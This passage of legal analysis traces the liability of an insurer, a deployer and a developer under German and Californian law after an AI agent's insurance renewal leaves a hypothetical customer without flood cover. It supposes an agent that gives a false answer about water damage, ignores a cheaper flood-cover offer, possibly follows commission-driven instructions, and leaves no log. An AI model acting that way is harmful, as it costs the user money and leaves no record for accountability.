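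The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer exclusions of this kind, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause many losses at once. But Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began selling cover for AI failures through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025.

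An exclusion doesn't reduce what the deployer owes Dana, but it may leave a small deployer unable to pay. Before she hands over the task, she has no practical way to check whether the deployer could pay.

### Dana's claims in Germany

Suppose first that Dana lives in Germany and that her old policy covered floods. Her claim against the insurer for the $10,000 fails because the new policy excludes floods. A German insurer must advise a customer when there is reason to, but not if a broker arranged the policy. The false answer about water damage threatens her remaining cover less than it would in some American states, because the insurer can withdraw only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. For lesser faults, it can normally end the policy with a month's notice or change its terms.

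Her best claim is against the deployer, under the German law on insurance brokers. A company counts as a broker if it gives the customer the impression of being one. In 2017 a Munich appeals court held that Check24, a comparison website, had a broker's duties to inform and advise although it worked online. A broker must ask about the customer's needs if there is reason to, and must base its advice on a sufficient number of insurers unless it expressly tells the customer that its selection is limited. A broker that breaches these duties owes the customer damages, and its terms of service can't exclude that liability.

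Dana could argue that two insurers were too few, and that anyone who had looked at her old policy would have asked about floods. If another insurer offered flood cover for $1,180, the deployer would have to put her in the position she would have been in with that policy. If it had no deductible, she would receive $9,960, which is the $10,000 minus the $40 she saved on the premium.

A missing log might even help her here by counting against the deployer. German brokers must document their advice, and the Federal Court of Justice held in 2014 that a broker who hasn't done so may have to prove that it gave the advice.

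Dana's position is much worse if the deployer is not a broker, for instance if she chose the insurer's website herself and told a general assistant to fill in the form. She would then have to prove that the service was faulty. If the assistant left a box for flood cover unticked, she might be unable to show without a log that it ever encountered the box, and German courts don't give her the broad access to an opponent's files that American courts allow.

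A claim against the developer would almost certainly fail, even with a good log. Dana has no contract with the developer, and German negligence law generally covers harm to health and property but not purely financial loss. The new product liability rules also exclude purely financial loss, so it makes no difference whether the agent reached the market before or after 9 December 2026.

### Dana's claims in California

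In California, the insurer again owes her nothing for the flood. The false answer is riskier for her there, because under the state's Insurance Code she can lose the rest of her cover over even an innocent mistake about a material fact.

To hold the deployer liable, Dana would first have to show that it owed her a broker's duty of care or that it broke its contract. A Californian broker must use reasonable care to obtain the cover a customer requests. The appeals court explained in *Fitzpatrick v. Hayes* (1997) that the broker normally doesn't have to suggest more unless it misrepresents the policy, the customer asks for a particular kind of cover, or the broker claims special expertise. Most American home insurance excludes floods, which people usually insure separately, so Dana would need to prove that she had flood cover before and that "renew" included it. Her old policy and chat history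 should be enough to prove both.

She would then have to show that the deployer's carelessness left her without flood cover. AB 316 prevents the deployer from blaming an autonomous program, but the deployer could still argue that a careful search would have found nothing suitable under $1,200. A log might show that the agent received an offer with flood cover at $1,180 and ignored it. Without a log, she would have to reconstruct the market from other insurers' records and might still not learn whether the agent had looked.

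Court procedures help her only if a log exists. In an ordinary lawsuit, she could demand the log, and if the deployer had deliberately destroyed it, jurors could hold that against the company. But if the deployer never recorded the subagent's work, there was no log to destroy. Her claim is also small enough for small claims court, where individuals can claim up to $12,500 and lawyers generally can't appear for either side. That court has no formal procedure for exchanging evidence before the hearing, so she would have to subpoena documents without knowing which ones exist.

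Even if she won, the deployer could invoke a cap like the ones above and offer her $240. She might defeat the cap by proving fraud over the commission, or by showing that the company arranged insurance without the licence California requires. Evidence of fraud would have to come largely from the deployer's own records, such as its standing instructions to the agent about which insurers to prefer.

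The developer is again the hardest to hold liable, since California also restricts negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. Even if a court made an exception, Dana would have to show that the model was at fault. The deployer's instructions or another company's subagent could have produced the same policy, and with no record of what each did, she couldn't rule either out.
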